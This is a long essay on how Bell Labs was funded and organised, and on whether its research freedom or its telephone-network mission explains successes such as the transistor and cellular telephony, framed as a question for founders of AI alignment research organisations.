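# Was Bell Labs driven by curiosity or by mission? What its history implies for AI alignment research labs

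## How Bell Labs was organised and paid for

Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, was the research and development arm of the American telephone monopoly from 1925 to 1984. It produced the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system, and people who plan new laboratories still disagree about why it did so well. The essay *Why Bell Labs Worked* credits the freedom that managers gave to gifted people, while Tsao (2025), in *Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future*, credits the practical problems that surrounded them. The disagreement matters to founders of AI safety organisations, who have to decide how far their researchers choose their own questions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the startup Timaeus have formed one such organisation, a nonprofit called Sequent, to do alignment research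 (research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend).

### A laboratory inside a telephone monopoly

Until 1984 the Bell System ran most telephone service in the United States. Its parent company, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), owned local companies such as New York Telephone and ran the long-distance lines itself. AT&T's subsidiary Western Electric made the telephones, switches and transmission equipment. Contracts bound these companies together. *Western Electric*, an account of the manufacturer, describes agreements that licensed the Bell patents to the local companies and others that set out what Western Electric had to supply to them.

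Bell Labs opened on 1 January 1925 in a building on West Street in New York. Most of its first staff came from Western Electric's engineering department, according to *Memories* (Noll, 2015), a history by an engineer who worked at Bell Labs in the 1960s. AT&T and Western Electric owned the new company jointly. The user of the research, the organisation that depended on the results and applied them, was therefore the laboratory's own family of companies. If a chemist found a better insulator, Western Electric could make it and the telephone companies could install it on their poles.

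Telephone customers paid for most of the civilian work. According to the encyclopedia entry *Bell Labs*, Western Electric paid the people who developed the products it manufactured, while AT&T used customers' monthly bills to pay for research and for systems engineering, the planning work described below. Noll puts the Bell System's total spending on research and development in the mid-1960s at about 2.8 per cent of its revenue, and research alone at about 0.3 per cent, or three cents of a $10 phone bill. AT&T was so big that these small percentages added up to a large sum. By the early 1980s Bell Labs had a budget of $2 billion a year, or roughly $7 billion in today's money, according to the journalist Gertner (2026) in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*.

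Military work was the large exception. Gertner said in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Jon Gertner* (2012) that it reached 40 per cent of the budget in some years, and that in the 1950s and 1960s it included a big part in designing missile systems such as the Nike Zeus.

AT&T's monopoly made Bell Labs' funding steady as well as large. Governments let AT&T operate without competitors and regulated it in exchange, so its income did not swing with the market as a manufacturer's does. John Pierce, who worked at Bell Labs from 1936 to 1971, thought this far more favourable to research than conditions in an ordinary manufacturing industry. Even so, Mervin Kelly, the physicist who became director of research in 1936 and president of Bell Labs in 1951, had to fight for funds. Pierce's memoir of him, *Mervin Joe Kelly* (1975), records that Kelly twice handed AT&T's president his resignation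 because important work was short of money, and that he got the money both times.

The monopoly that allowed Bell Labs researchers to be patient also made customers wait for new technology. Drawing on his work co-writing a history of Western Electric, Butler (2010) points out in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* that a monopoly could afford basic research partly because it could spread out the introduction of disruptive inventions until they had earned an adequate return. AT&T often waited to use its own laboratory's results.

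In January 1956, a consent decree, which is a settlement with the force of a court order, ended a federal antitrust case against AT&T. The decree required the Bell System to license all its existing patents free of charge to any applicant except a few named companies, such as RCA and General Electric, according to the mailing-list summary *Background on Bell Labs and impact on patents produced after 1956 consent decree*. AT&T kept its monopoly and its manufacturer but, as Gertner notes, had to confine its business to communications.

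### How much of it was research

Basic research aims to increase understanding, with no specific product in mind. Applied research aims to solve a specific practical problem. Development is scheduled work that turns a known result into a reliable product. Most Bell Labs staff worked in development.

The economist Richard Nelson studied Bell Labs around 1960. His paper *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962) puts its staff at about 11,000: a third professional scientists and engineers, a third technical aides, and a third clerical and support staff. About 85 per cent of the professionals developed specific devices and systems for the telephone network or the military. The other 15 per cent, some 500 people, were the research staff, and a large part of their budget went to work with no specific practical objective.

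Other writers give different figures for the research share, partly because they divide by different totals. Nelson's 500 researchers were less than 5 per cent of all staff. Noll, who also counts all staff, gives about 6 per cent for most of the laboratory's history. He puts research at 12 per cent of the budget, since some research money went to advanced development groups outside the formal research area. Bell Labs also kept growing, to about 15,000 staff in the late 1960s and about 25,000 in the early 1980s by Gertner's figures. On any of these counts, the argument about scientific freedom concerns a small minority of staff. Most of the others had a boss and an assigned project.

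### Kelly's three areas of work

In 1950 Kelly described to the Royal Society in London how Bell Labs was organised. He divided its technical work into three areas, which differed mainly in their timetables.

Research ran without a schedule, and so did "fundamental development", Kelly's name for the early work of finding out what a new discovery could do and how to make things with it. According to *Rebel Labs* (2024), an essay that quotes the lecture at length, Kelly stressed "an atmosphere of freedom" and the need to keep researchers on research. Once a line of research looked useful, managers set up a fundamental development group beside it. The researchers advised this group but did not join it, because Kelly feared that they would lose touch with the forefront of their own fields. He left the group's work unscheduled because, as Pierce explains, nobody can predict how long it will take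 to get a useful device out of really new ideas.

By contrast, Kelly wanted the development of specific systems to be "closely programmed". Engineers built a laboratory model, then a preproduction model for field trials, and then prepared a final design for Western Electric to manufacture. From 1943 Kelly also planned branch laboratories at Western Electric's plants, which put the people finishing a design next to the people who would make it.

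Systems engineering linked research and development. Its staff studied new knowledge from research and how the telephone network ran in practice, then worked out which research results were worth using, and where. They decided which systems Bell Labs should develop, what each should do and cost, and the broad technical plan. AT&T had employed people to do such studies for years before moving them to Bell Labs in 1934. Kelly set up Systems Engineering under that name in 1948 and gave its staff a part in carrying out projects as well as planning them. Pierce says some of them took this as a responsibility to control development.

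Kelly assigned about 10 per cent of his scientific and technical staff to this work, mostly from research, development and telephone operations. If Kelly and Nelson counted staff the same way, there were two systems engineers for every three researchers. Eric Gilliam of the Good Science Project, a group that studies how science is run, puts the ratio nearer one to one. Either way, it was a large commitment, since these people had unusual analytical talent and could have been doing research or development instead.

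Kelly's favourite example was the Nike anti-aircraft missile. Before development began, a planning study found that existing knowledge would meet the military's requirements except in one area of radar technology. Bell Labs took on the missile only after researchers had closed that gap. Kelly said he knew of large military projects that had mixed research into development, probably to save time, and had lost time as a result. He was defending his own system and gave no figures, but it is clear how this could cause delays. No one can reliably predict how long an unsolved scientific problem will take, and the study kept such problems out of the development programme.

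Pierce admired the scheme but thought it fragile. He warned that under weak leaders, research could easily drift away from the organisation's purpose, or the organisation could stop listening to its researchers. Systems engineers could fall out of date and lose their understanding of both sides. He thought Kelly had bridged these gaps through his knowledge and force of character, and that even Kelly had found it hard.

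### What a systems engineer did

Much of a systems engineer's job was knowing dull details about the network. In *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, Gilliam gives examples such as which parts wore out, what repairs cost and which technical faults were holding up service. Researchers had little reason to read maintenance budgets, nor did repair crews have much reason to suspect that a metallurgist could help. Gilliam cites a plastic cable covering that, according to one Bell Labs executive, saved more than the laboratory's entire research budget for the decade in which chemists developed it. He uses it to illustrate the kind of problem systems engineers were there to spot, but does not show that one of them spotted this one.

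The work on cellular telephones is better documented. In January 1966, rumours circulated that the Federal Communications Commission, which allocates radio frequencies, might give Bell Labs a larger share. Two systems engineers, Dick Frenkiel and Phil Porter, had the job of working out what to do with it. Frenkiel had previously worked on machines that played recorded announcements, such as the day's date.

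They began with a short memo from 1947, in which the Bell engineers Doug Ring and Rae Young had proposed dividing the map into a honeycomb of hexagonal cells. Neighbouring cells would use different frequencies, and cells further apart could use the same ones again, so a small allocation would serve many more callers than a single large antenna could. The memo had left nearly everything else open, and Frenkiel and Porter spent most of 1966 on what was missing. Three of the problems were conceptual:

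- How large should a cell be? Each one needed a base station, and base stations were expensive, so the fewer the better.
- How do you split a cell? The service would start with few users and large cells, and the cells would have to shrink as more people joined.
- How do you hand a call from one cell to the next while the caller is moving, without disturbing the conversation? Nobody had ever done it.

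The two men covered their office walls with maps and climbed ladders in various parts of the country to count hills. About a year in, Joel Engel, who had a doctorate in electrical engineering, joined them. He was assigned to work on a pager, which he found dull, and he worked on the cellular project in his spare time.

By the end the three had approximate answers to hundreds of technical questions and had calculated that the service would be profitable. They had modest customers in mind, such as estate agents and doctors who made house calls. Development engineers then did the hard physical work. Bill Jakes led crews who drove thousands of miles in vans full of recording equipment to learn how distance and obstacles affected a signal. Gerry DiPiazza's team built hardware in a stripped-out trailer home near Philadelphia and tested it on the road at midnight, when there was less interference.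 The systems engineers stayed on to help coordinate the work. Bell Labs began testing a network in Chicago in the late 1970s, thirty years after the memo.

According to Gilliam, the cellular project needed someone to turn an old idea into questions that engineers could answer, and to check that none of them was hopeless before the company spent serious money. It did not need a great scientific discovery. But cellular is an example picked in hindsight because it succeeded. Bell Labs also developed the Picturephone, a 1960s video telephone that Gertner counts among its misses because it was too expensive and clunky for its day. Systems engineers were supposed to judge cost and usefulness, so their checks did not catch everything.

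### Motive and problem choice

The motives of researchers at Bell Labs are hard to sort into curiosity and mission. Nelson studied the semiconductor group that invented the transistor and found that several members had little interest in practical uses, while others wanted both a theory and a device. The project produced both. William Shockley, who led the work, said in his Nobel lecture that people often asked him whether an experiment was pure or applied, but he thought it more important to know whether it would yield new and probably enduring knowledge about nature. Nelson concluded that the line between basic and applied research is fuzzy, though he still thought some projects were clearly more basic than others. He also noticed that people at Bell Labs grew defensive when anyone suggested that their fundamental research had impure motives, which is a reason to be careful with what they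 said about themselves.

Problem choice, meaning which question a researcher works on and who decides, is easier to observe than curiosity. The head of a laboratory can also set it, whereas nobody can order a physicist to be curious. But who chose a problem is often a poor guide to the kind of work it required. Engel picked the cellular project himself, out of interest, and the work was as practical as any at Bell Labs. The researchers who tackled the Nike radar problem were assigned a question from a planning study, and they had to find new knowledge to answer it.

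## Four explanations of why research freedom worked there

Most writers on Bell Labs agree that its researchers had unusual freedom for people in industry. They disagree about why the freedom paid off.

### Leaving the choice to the scientist

*Why Bell Labs Worked* offers the popular explanation that managers gave gifted people freedom, but it doesn't explain why those people would work on anything a telephone company could use. Nelson's study of the transistor group gives a more rigorous version, based on who has the relevant information.

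Nelson argued that scientists at the edge of a field often sense whether a line of work is promising before they can say why. They can give good reasons only later, once the hunch has become a hypothesis. A research director lacks this knowledge, and the scientists cannot explain it in a memo, so a director who picks the projects has worse information than they do. Nelson set two conditions for letting the scientists choose. Their aims have to coincide with the company's, and the work must not require many people to coordinate, because a central manager knows better than any individual what everyone else is doing. He thought basic research usually met the second condition, since only a few people need to coordinate at any one time and they tend to know each other's work.

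Freedom also lets scientists leave a project that is going stale and join a colleague's more promising one without waiting for an executive to reassign them. Their curiosity, their reputation and their future at the laboratory all give them reason to move. Nelson compared them to entrepreneurs leaving a dying industry, though he admitted that scientists have no equivalent of prices to guide them. He suspected that freedom mattered even more for generating new projects than for sorting people among existing ones. Freedom also helped Bell Labs recruit many scientists who would not have worked at any other industrial laboratory, even though its pay was not especially good for one, because they could keep the customs of academic science.

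Nelson thought the results would suit a telephone company because a major advance in understanding will probably have practical uses somewhere, and a company with a wide range of technology can expect to use some of them. He concluded that such a company should choose research by its scientific promise, not by the value of one predicted invention. For many companies with few products, he thought basic research made no sense at all. Later data fit his argument about breadth. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) studied French firms between 2000 and 2006 and found that those with a broader range of activities put a larger share of their research money into basic research. This finding describes how firms behave, but it doesn't show whether Nelson was right about letting scientists choose.

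Nelson made the most careful argument for freedom at Bell Labs, but he added that research had to stay in fields useful to the company. Management ensured this mainly through hiring. Bell Labs had no geneticists and few organic chemists, and it expanded the fields most likely to help with communications. Managers avoided pressing scientists to drop a new interest. If the work proved useful, others might join in and start a new area of research. If it didn't, managers would eventually ask the scientist to "return to the fold, or leave". They gave young recruits less freedom than senior people.

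### Why a company would pay for basic research

Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian at Stanford, asked why a private company would spend its own money on basic research. Such research looks like a bad investment because nobody knows whether it will produce anything useful, and competitors can often use whatever it does produce. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a summary of Rosenberg's 1990 paper of that name, lists several answers.

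Rosenberg's first main answer to why companies do basic research is that they often do it without meaning to. Their staff set out to solve a practical problem and stumble on a fundamental finding, which sometimes wins a Nobel Prize. His second is that basic research pays off slowly if at all, so it suits established firms that can plan far ahead, although investors may also back a small biotechnology firm in the hope of a very large return. His third is that taking part in a research community may be the best way for a firm to keep up with it. He also suggested that employees have their own reasons for wanting to do basic research, and that in markets where the government is the only buyer, firms can use such research to advertise their competence.

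Rosenberg expanded on the first answer in a later essay, OpenMind's *Radical Innovations*, with many examples from Bell Labs. Engineers improve a technology until they reach a limit they cannot pass without understanding some part of nature better. Scientists then have a question to study, and their employer has a financial reason to want the answer. Telephone engineers met many such limits, partly because their equipment had to work where repairs were very expensive or impossible, such as on the ocean floor and in space. When the polyethylene sheathing on Atlantic cables failed early, Bell Labs had to study the plastic's structure, and this work advanced polymer chemistry. Karl Jansky, and later Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, made major discoveries in astronomy while tracing noise in radio equipment.

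Rosenberg concluded from cases like these that sorting research into basic and applied by the researcher's motive is "a hopeless quest", because nobody can predict what kind of knowledge research will produce. He also thought that academic scientists talked too much about individual autonomy, and that how well a country's scientists responded to the needs of the wider society mattered more for its economy. He pointed out that Britain long won more Nobel Prizes per head than the United States but failed to stay competitive in radar, jet engines, penicillin and CT scanners, all of which it had originated.

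Rosenberg's Bell Labs examples are all successes, and he does not say how many investigations of noise found nothing of scientific interest. A company can also stop investigating a puzzle once its telephones work. Accident explains how Bell Labs came across fundamental questions, but not why managers let people pursue them, which requires another explanation, such as patience or access.

Those reasons can weaken. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) note in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* that corporate research was already declining when Rosenberg published his paper. Basic and applied research together fell from 28 per cent of American companies' research and development spending in 1985 to less than 20 per cent in 2015. They suggest that universities and start-ups had become increasingly attractive sources of inventions. If they are right, many companies gave up running laboratories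 when they found another way to benefit from new science.

### A network full of problems

Gertner places more weight on the problems that surrounded the researchers. Penzias told him that Bell Labs was "a problem-rich environment". Gertner explains in his 2026 article that nobody had built a telephone network like this before, so engineers had to work out how to get a call from New York to London, then how to carry a million calls a day, and then how to bill everyone for them.

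Besides AT&T's money and monopoly, the article credits Kelly's choice of people. He hired brilliant scientists during the Depression, when most companies and universities could not afford to. He also mixed physicists with chemists, metallurgists and engineers because he thought new ideas came from friction between different approaches. But Gertner tends to think the "ultimate secret" was the connection to a factory and a working network. Researchers knew the Bell System would build and use an idea if it was good enough. When the chemist Morris Tanenbaum got a silicon transistor to work in 1955, he wrote in his notebook that it "should be a cinch to make".

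Gertner's 2012 book, *The Idea Factory*, describes a different benefit of the same connection. After Pierce left Bell Labs for the California Institute of Technology, he observed that nobody could tell a professor what to do, but nobody deeply cared what the professor was doing either. At Bell Labs people cared, because the network needed the work. The benefit described in the book is a reason for researchers to do the work, while the one in the article is a way for their results to be used, and a laboratory could have either without the other.

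Gertner also gives a reason not to rely on the network alone as the explanation. John Mayo, a later president of Bell Labs, told him that we can only speculate about why Kelly's generation invested so heavily in "the unknown". Nobody forced them to fund mathematicians such as Claude Shannon or early work on solid-state materials. Telephone companies elsewhere also had networks and problems to solve, but they did not do this kind of research.

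Gilliam goes further than Gertner and argues that management steered researchers towards useful problems. He says researchers had a "long leash, but a narrow fence", and rejects the popular picture of Bell Labs as a home for idle curiosity. Basic researchers had no boss in the ordinary sense, but they knew their projects should have some bearing on the telephone business. They could not refuse a request for help from colleagues in applied work, and Gilliam says these consultations gave them ideas for basic research. Systems engineers also brought them problems. Researchers chose their own problems within a field that mattered to their employer, an arrangement Tanenbaum called "circumscribed freedom".

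Gilliam relies mainly on Pierce, who was told on arrival to research vacuum tubes and then left to himself. Pierce called this "close to cruel and unusual punishment". His managers had surrounded him with people who needed better tubes, and he learned what was worth doing by talking to them. He later guessed that for every person who needs more freedom, ten need more help in finding their way. His story is good evidence that a new researcher can have too much freedom. It is weaker evidence that managers deliberately steered researchers, since Pierce described "osmosis rather than direction".

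Nelson and Gilliam both quote the same remark by James Fisk, a president of Bell Labs. Fisk estimated that out of a thousand scientific problems, about a hundred would be interesting but only one or two would be truly rewarding to both science and the company. He wanted an atmosphere that made choosing those "a matter of individual responsibility and essentially automatic". Nelson took this as a policy of letting scientists choose, while Gilliam takes it as a goal that managers needed rules and systems engineers to reach. The remark fits both readings, but it only describes Fisk's aim and doesn't show how often his researchers found the one or two.

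### Discovery and invention in one cycle

Venkatesh Narayanamurti of Harvard thinks the words "basic" and "applied" are part of the problem. He and his co-authors object to the linear model of innovation, in which scientists discover something, engineers apply it and companies bring it to market. They associate this model mainly with *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Vannevar Bush's 1945 report arguing for government funding of basic research.

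The political scientist Donald Stokes had already tried to improve on the linear model in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997). He classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, whether it aims at a practical use. Niels Bohr's physics was aimed only at understanding, and Thomas Edison's inventions only at use. Louis Pasteur wanted both, so Stokes named this combination "Pasteur's quadrant" and called the work in it "use-inspired basic research". The transistor is an obvious example from Bell Labs, and Narayanamurti and Tsao place it in this quadrant in *Three Common Misconceptions About the Nature and Nurture of Research*.

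Narayanamurti, Odumosu and Vinsel (2013) argue in *The Discovery-Invention Cycle* that Stokes did not go far enough. He kept the old vocabulary and classified research by what the researchers wanted at the outset, though much of its importance might come from what other people did with it decades later. They propose classifying research by its results instead. A discovery is new knowledge about the world, and an invention is knowledge that results in a new tool, device or process for a particular purpose. Each can lead to further discoveries or inventions.

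Narayanamurti and his colleagues illustrate this cycle with related Nobel Prizes in physics. Zhores Alferov and Herbert Kroemer developed semiconductors made of thin layers of different materials, which allowed faster transistors and better lasers. Horst Störmer and his collaborators then built the layers so that electrons moved through them far more easily. Störmer and Daniel Tsui cooled such a device to a few degrees above absolute zero, put it in a very strong magnetic field, and found what appeared to be particles with a third of an electron's charge. Two inventions had led to a discovery, the reverse of the linear model. Narayanamurti and his colleagues conclude that radical innovation depends much more on how long researchers have than on what motivates them.

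Narayanamurti and Odumosu developed the idea into a book, *Cycles of Invention and Discovery* (2016). *The End of the Line* (2017), a review in Issues in Science and Technology, agreed that the linear model was wrong as a general account but said the book failed "to build a persuasive case" for its replacement. The criticism has merit, because if discoveries and inventions can each lead to either, it is hard to think of a successful technology whose history would not fit the cycle. Examples drawn from Nobel Prizes also cannot show what separates a good laboratory from a bad one. Economists, moreover, had needed little persuading that the linear model was wrong. "Everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead," Rosenberg wrote in 1991, in a passage reprinted by Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022). But Narayanamurti and Odumosu were writing about government funders, who in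 their view still followed it.

A later version with more parts appears in Narayanamurti and Tsao's *How Technoscientific Knowledge Advances* (2024), which describes six mechanisms in two "flavors" and says that Bell Labs nurtured all of them. Bell Labs inspired the scheme, so it cannot be an independent test of it.

*The Genesis of Technoscientific Revolutions* (2021), by Narayanamurti and Jeff Tsao of Sandia National Laboratories, gives management advice that is more specific than the theory. Tsao summarises it in *The Structure and Evolution of Science and Technology* (2022). The book argues that researchers look for surprises that overturn what people believe, while developers consolidate what people already know. These tasks call for such different attitudes that managers should insulate research culturally from development, though without isolating researchers intellectually. Because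 nobody can schedule a surprise, an organisation should give research leaders a block of money to fund people rather than projects. Tsao adds that leaders have to balance the organisation's focus against individual freedom, and that research is not a matter of gathering researchers for "free range" pursuits.

Tsao acknowledges that the "data" behind this advice were the experience of the authors and of people who had led very successful laboratories. That gives the advice some weight, but the authors did not compare these laboratories with others that followed the same principles and achieved little.

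### Where the explanations conflict

All these writers allow researchers some freedom to choose their own problems, but they differ over how much help researchers need in choosing. Nelson thought a director was usually a worse judge of a project than the scientist working on it. Gilliam thinks finding the best problems is a separate profession and an organisation should not leave it to researchers.

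Both could be right, because they are talking about different kinds of knowledge. A physicist can tell whether an approach to semiconductors looks promising, and a systems engineer can tell what AT&T spends on repairing cables. They disagree about how well scientific promise predicts usefulness. Nelson assumed that it does so well for a company as broad as AT&T, in which case researchers need little steering once the company has hired in the right fields. If scientific promise is a poor predictor, a laboratory whose scientists choose their own work can do excellent research that its owner has no use for.

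They also disagree about how close research should sit to development. A rule that researchers may never refuse a request for help pulls them towards other people's immediate problems, which is what Narayanamurti and Tsao want to protect them from. Nelson describes a compromise at Bell Labs. Research shared a building with development and systems engineering, so people met all the time, but managers discouraged researchers from taking a device beyond a simple working model. Pierce cared most about keeping research connected to other work, and called a research institute with no ties to teaching, manufacturing or operations "a terribly sterile idea". Tsao, by contrast, says a good future laboratory could be a small institute funded by philanthropy.

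Accounts differ on whether to emphasize the money or the practical tie. The National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) stresses the money, which was more than enough to pay for "unfettered investigations" over almost six decades. Gertner accepts that money mattered but thinks the practical tie mattered more. The history of Bell Labs alone cannot show which is right, because AT&T supplied both.

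Xerox is a partial comparison. Arora and his co-authors recount that it became the standard example of a company that could not profit from the many inventions of its own laboratory, Xerox PARC. This suggests that a well-funded laboratory can invent a great deal even if its parent company doesn't take up the results. Xerox was a manufacturer too, so owning factories was not enough for it to profit from PARC's inventions.

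The answer also depends on what counts as success. Gertner says Bell Labs managers called something an innovation only once it had been deployed widely and had made a difference. By that standard, the factory and the network were bound to look decisive. He also notes that some of the laboratory's Nobel Prizes were for theoretical breakthroughs that did not immediately lead to a technology. Money and freedom are the more likely explanation for those.

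## What the historical record shows about who chose the problems

People cite the transistor more than any other Bell Labs success, and they draw opposite lessons from it. Gertner wrote in the New York Times that its inventors "were not seeking profits. They were seeking understanding" (reprinted in Physics Today's *New York Times profiles Bell Labs ivory tower with a factory downstairs*). Nelson, who read laboratory records and talked to the scientists, found that the men who ran the decisive experiments were trying to build an amplifier. Managers chose the field, a group leader chose the goal and individual scientists chose the experiments, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

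### How the transistor came about

A telephone signal fades as it travels, so long lines need amplifiers. In the 1930s these were vacuum tubes, which were bulky, fragile and short-lived. Hoddeson's *The roots of solid-state research at Bell Labs* reports that Kelly came to believe engineers could make a better amplifier from a solid material if physicists first understood how such materials worked. In 1936 he hired Shockley, a young theorist, who soon joined a small group of independent researchers. Another member, Foster Nix, remembered their instructions as "You do whatever you please". Kelly had a practical purpose for the group, but he did not assign its members problems.

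In the war work that followed, researchers were not free to choose their problems. Radar needed better detectors, so researchers at Bell Labs and Purdue University learned to make very pure silicon and germanium and to add exact traces of other elements. Both materials are semiconductors, which conduct electricity less well than metals. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* quotes Pierce as later saying that without these advances nobody would have had "a ghost of a chance" of making a transistor.

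As the war ended, Shockley persuaded Kelly and other managers to bring solid-state physicists, chemists and metallurgists together in one group. Nelson puts the decision in the summer of 1945, though Hoddeson dates the formal authorisation to January. The group cost about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists, and probably fewer than half of them worked on semiconductors. Managers expected the research to improve several kinds of telephone equipment and did not commit to any one device. The early reports gave the project's purpose as advancing knowledge of semiconductors and never mentioned an amplifier, although Shockley badly wanted to make one.

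He calculated that an external electric field would change the number of electrons free to move inside a piece of semiconductor. A weak signal could then control a much stronger current. In experiments, the effect was about a thousandth of what he had predicted and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

According to a 2010 letter by Michael Riordan about an article Butler co-wrote, Shockley asked John Bardeen, a newly hired theorist, to find out why. Bardeen proposed that electrons were getting stuck at the surface of the material, in what he called surface states, and blocking the field from reaching the interior. He and the experimenter Walter Brattain then studied these states for more than a year, both to test the theory and to find a way round the problem. In late 1947 they placed two metal contacts close together on a germanium crystal and noticed that connecting a battery to one contact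 increased the current through the other. The device was an amplifier, but it did not work the way Shockley had planned, and they had not set up that experiment hoping to find one.

To explain the device, the group had to revise its picture of how semiconductors conduct. Electrons carry most of the current in some crystals, and "holes", the gaps that missing electrons leave, carry most of it in others. Physicists had concentrated on whichever was more numerous, but the new device depended on the scarcer kind. Shockley used this idea to design a second, sturdier transistor on paper, and Bell Labs had a reliable version by 1951. The three men shared the Nobel Prize in 1956, not in 1952, the year given in Nelson's paper.

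Supporters of research freedom can point to the time Bardeen and Brattain spent on surface states. Nelson says the group worked for about two years without pressure for practical results. A manager with a deadline might well have told them to try another design. The writer Joel Shurkin says in PBS's *Solid State Science Takes Root at Bell* that their boss, Shockley, "had enough brains to leave them alone," though Shurkin isn't sure Shockley did so deliberately.

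But Bardeen studied surfaces because a device had failed, and the researchers who discovered an amplifier by accident had been looking for one. Nelson thought this interest in devices mattered a great deal. Researchers at Purdue were doing work that might have led to the transistor, and he considered a strong university department the main alternative source of such inventions, provided that some of its scientists cared about devices. If someone without that interest had worked out Shockley's theory, he thought, people would probably have taken a while to see that it could lead to an amplifier.

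David Slepian, a Bell Labs mathematician, said that research "should be random in the small, but not in the large", which fits the lab's history well. In the oral history *John R. Pierce*, his colleague Pierce (1979) took this to mean that nobody should constrain a researcher's next step, but that it helps to have colleagues working in the same general area.

### Steering without orders

Leaders of Bell Labs denied that they directed research at all. Oliver Buckley, its president, wrote to the New York Times in 1949 that directing research was the one thing a director of research "must never do". But a 1954 Business Week article, quoted in Invention & Technology, called the researchers' freedom partly "illusory", because the laboratory had selected and trained people so carefully that they would do what it wanted without pressure.

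Nelson's evidence on hiring supports Business Week's account. For example, Bell Labs had only a handful of people in solid-state physics in 1946. Shockley's requests for more people were stronger because semiconductor research looked promising, and by 1952 he headed a separate transistor physics department. The laboratory also tended to attract scientists who liked devices, so some of the steering happened before anyone started work.

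Fisk's policy depended on this filter. Fisk claimed that there was "no difference between good science and good science relevant to our business". This is hard to believe of science in general, and Nelson noted that advances in magnetism would do more for AT&T than advances in botany. The claim is much more plausible for a staff that managers had already picked for their interest in solids, signals and circuits.

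Once hired, researchers came across practical questions in the shared buildings and when colleagues asked them for help. Nelson believed this informal help was vital to the transistor and that no manager could have planned it, but he admitted he had found few specific examples.

When Pierce started in 1936, his managers assigned him to vacuum tubes, a subject he said he could hardly have known less about, and left him on his own to find a problem to work on. That is probably the hardest part for a beginner. "Too much freedom is horrible," Pierce said of that time, though he thought very narrow direction was bad too. His experience doesn't fit Nelson's report that newcomers had less freedom, so either that practice came later or managers applied it unevenly.

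The transistor also went through the kind of handover that Kelly favoured. Early in 1948 managers set up a development group under J. A. Morton to improve the first transistor, which might change its behaviour if someone slammed a door. By 1950 more people worked on development than on research, and Bell Labs eventually spent more on making transistors reliable and cheap than it had on discovering them. The original research group took no part in this work. Shockley spent most of 1949 writing a book on semiconductor theory, in which he described his second, better transistor. He might have taken longer to develop it if Kelly had put him in charge of fixing the first.

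Researchers who needed large equipment had less freedom than those who needed only time. In the late 1950s Pierce wanted to bounce radio signals off Echo, a metal-coated balloon satellite a hundred feet across. Kelly thought it was a poor idea, and Pierce struggled to get support at first. After Kelly retired, his successor, Fisk, thought satellites might be of some use, and NASA launched Echo in 1960.

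### Two discoveries in radio noise

Karl Jansky also needed expensive equipment. He joined Bell Labs in 1928 and studied the static that interfered with long-distance radio calls. He found a steady hiss with no known source, and by 1933 he had traced it to the Milky Way. This began radio astronomy, but he soon left the subject. Nelson cites him as a first-rate scientist whose managers asked him to change his line of research. According to the American Institute of Physics, Jansky proposed building a thirty-metre dish antenna, but Bell Labs reassigned him because it saw no way to remove the interference and so had no business problem left to solve.

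Jansky's supervisor, Friis, denied stopping his research. In *Karl Jansky* (1965), Friis wrote that Jansky was free to continue but dropped the subject in 1938, after five years without encouragement from any astronomer. He added that Jansky would have needed a large steerable antenna, which the radio group did not know about at the time, and that neither of them foresaw radio astronomy. Friis had an interest in clearing his own name, and Jansky, who had died fifteen years earlier, could not respond. Kellermann and Bouton, who describe Jansky's letters to his father, mention pressure to do defence work and growing tension between Jansky and Friis.

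Either way, Jansky did not get the antenna. Grote Reber, a radio amateur, mapped the Milky Way instead, using a thirty-foot dish. Even if Friis is right, Jansky had little freedom as an experimenter, because he had permission but not the means to use it.

Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson had the instrument they needed because of a communications project. Echo returned only about a billionth of a billionth of a watt, so engineers at the Holmdel laboratory in New Jersey built a receiving antenna that picked up very little noise from the ground. Almost five years later, Penzias and Wilson used it to discover the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, for which a telephone company had no obvious use. Pierce says that no other antenna in the world allowed such an accurate measurement of absolute noise. In their case, the mission mattered more for the equipment it provided than for guiding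 what they studied.

### Shannon and Anderson

Before Claude Shannon founded information theory, the mathematics of how much information a channel can carry, he worked on aiming guns, on codes and on carrying calls more efficiently, and he often advised colleagues in applied work. Managers then let him do as he liked, apparently as a reward. He is the favourite example of a genius whom managers left to play, but Gilliam points out that most of the stories about him juggling, building chess machines and riding a unicycle down the corridors date from this later period. When he left for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1956, he told his supervisor that his freedom had always seemed "something of a special favor".

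Gilliam thinks Shannon achieved little in those years compared with his earlier work. This doesn't show that freedom made him less productive, since few people follow a result like information theory with another, whatever their terms of employment. Physics World's *What made Bell Labs special?* (2012) dates his decline to after he left. Nothing in Gilliam's account suggests that a manager assigned him information theory, either. But a founder who copies the unicycle years is copying Shannon's reward for information theory, not the conditions in which he developed it.

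Philip Anderson, a theoretical physicist who arrived in 1949, fits the mission view badly. Chandra, Coleman and Yu (2025), in *Philip Warren Anderson*, describe a laboratory with little bureaucracy, where the theorists formed their own department in 1956 and could take sabbaticals abroad. From 1967 to 1975 Anderson was also a part-time professor at Cambridge. Some of his work helped explain how certain fundamental particles acquire mass, a question with no evident relevance to telephones.

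Anderson's most famous result could support the mission view, because it came from the laboratory's core business. After George Feher's experiments on semiconductors, Anderson found that disorder in a material can trap electron waves and turn a metal into an insulator. That explains where he found one of his problems, but not why AT&T paid him to pursue the others. Recruitment is a likelier reason. Nelson counted it among the benefits of giving researchers freedom, and Riordan names Anderson among the physicists who would otherwise have gone straight to a university.

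### Money, jobs and a young field

Like Pierce, Riordan credits AT&T's monopoly, and he notes that General Electric and IBM, which also did basic research, had monopolies or near-monopolies too. Income from a monopoly was probably necessary but not enough. In 1930 AT&T already had its monopoly and its network, yet Invention & Technology says Bell Labs did not stand out from the laboratories of General Electric, RCA or Du Pont. Bell Labs researchers also had no general right to choose their work. In the 1920s Clinton Davisson had to persuade managers to let him study electron waves, and he later won a Nobel Prize for it.

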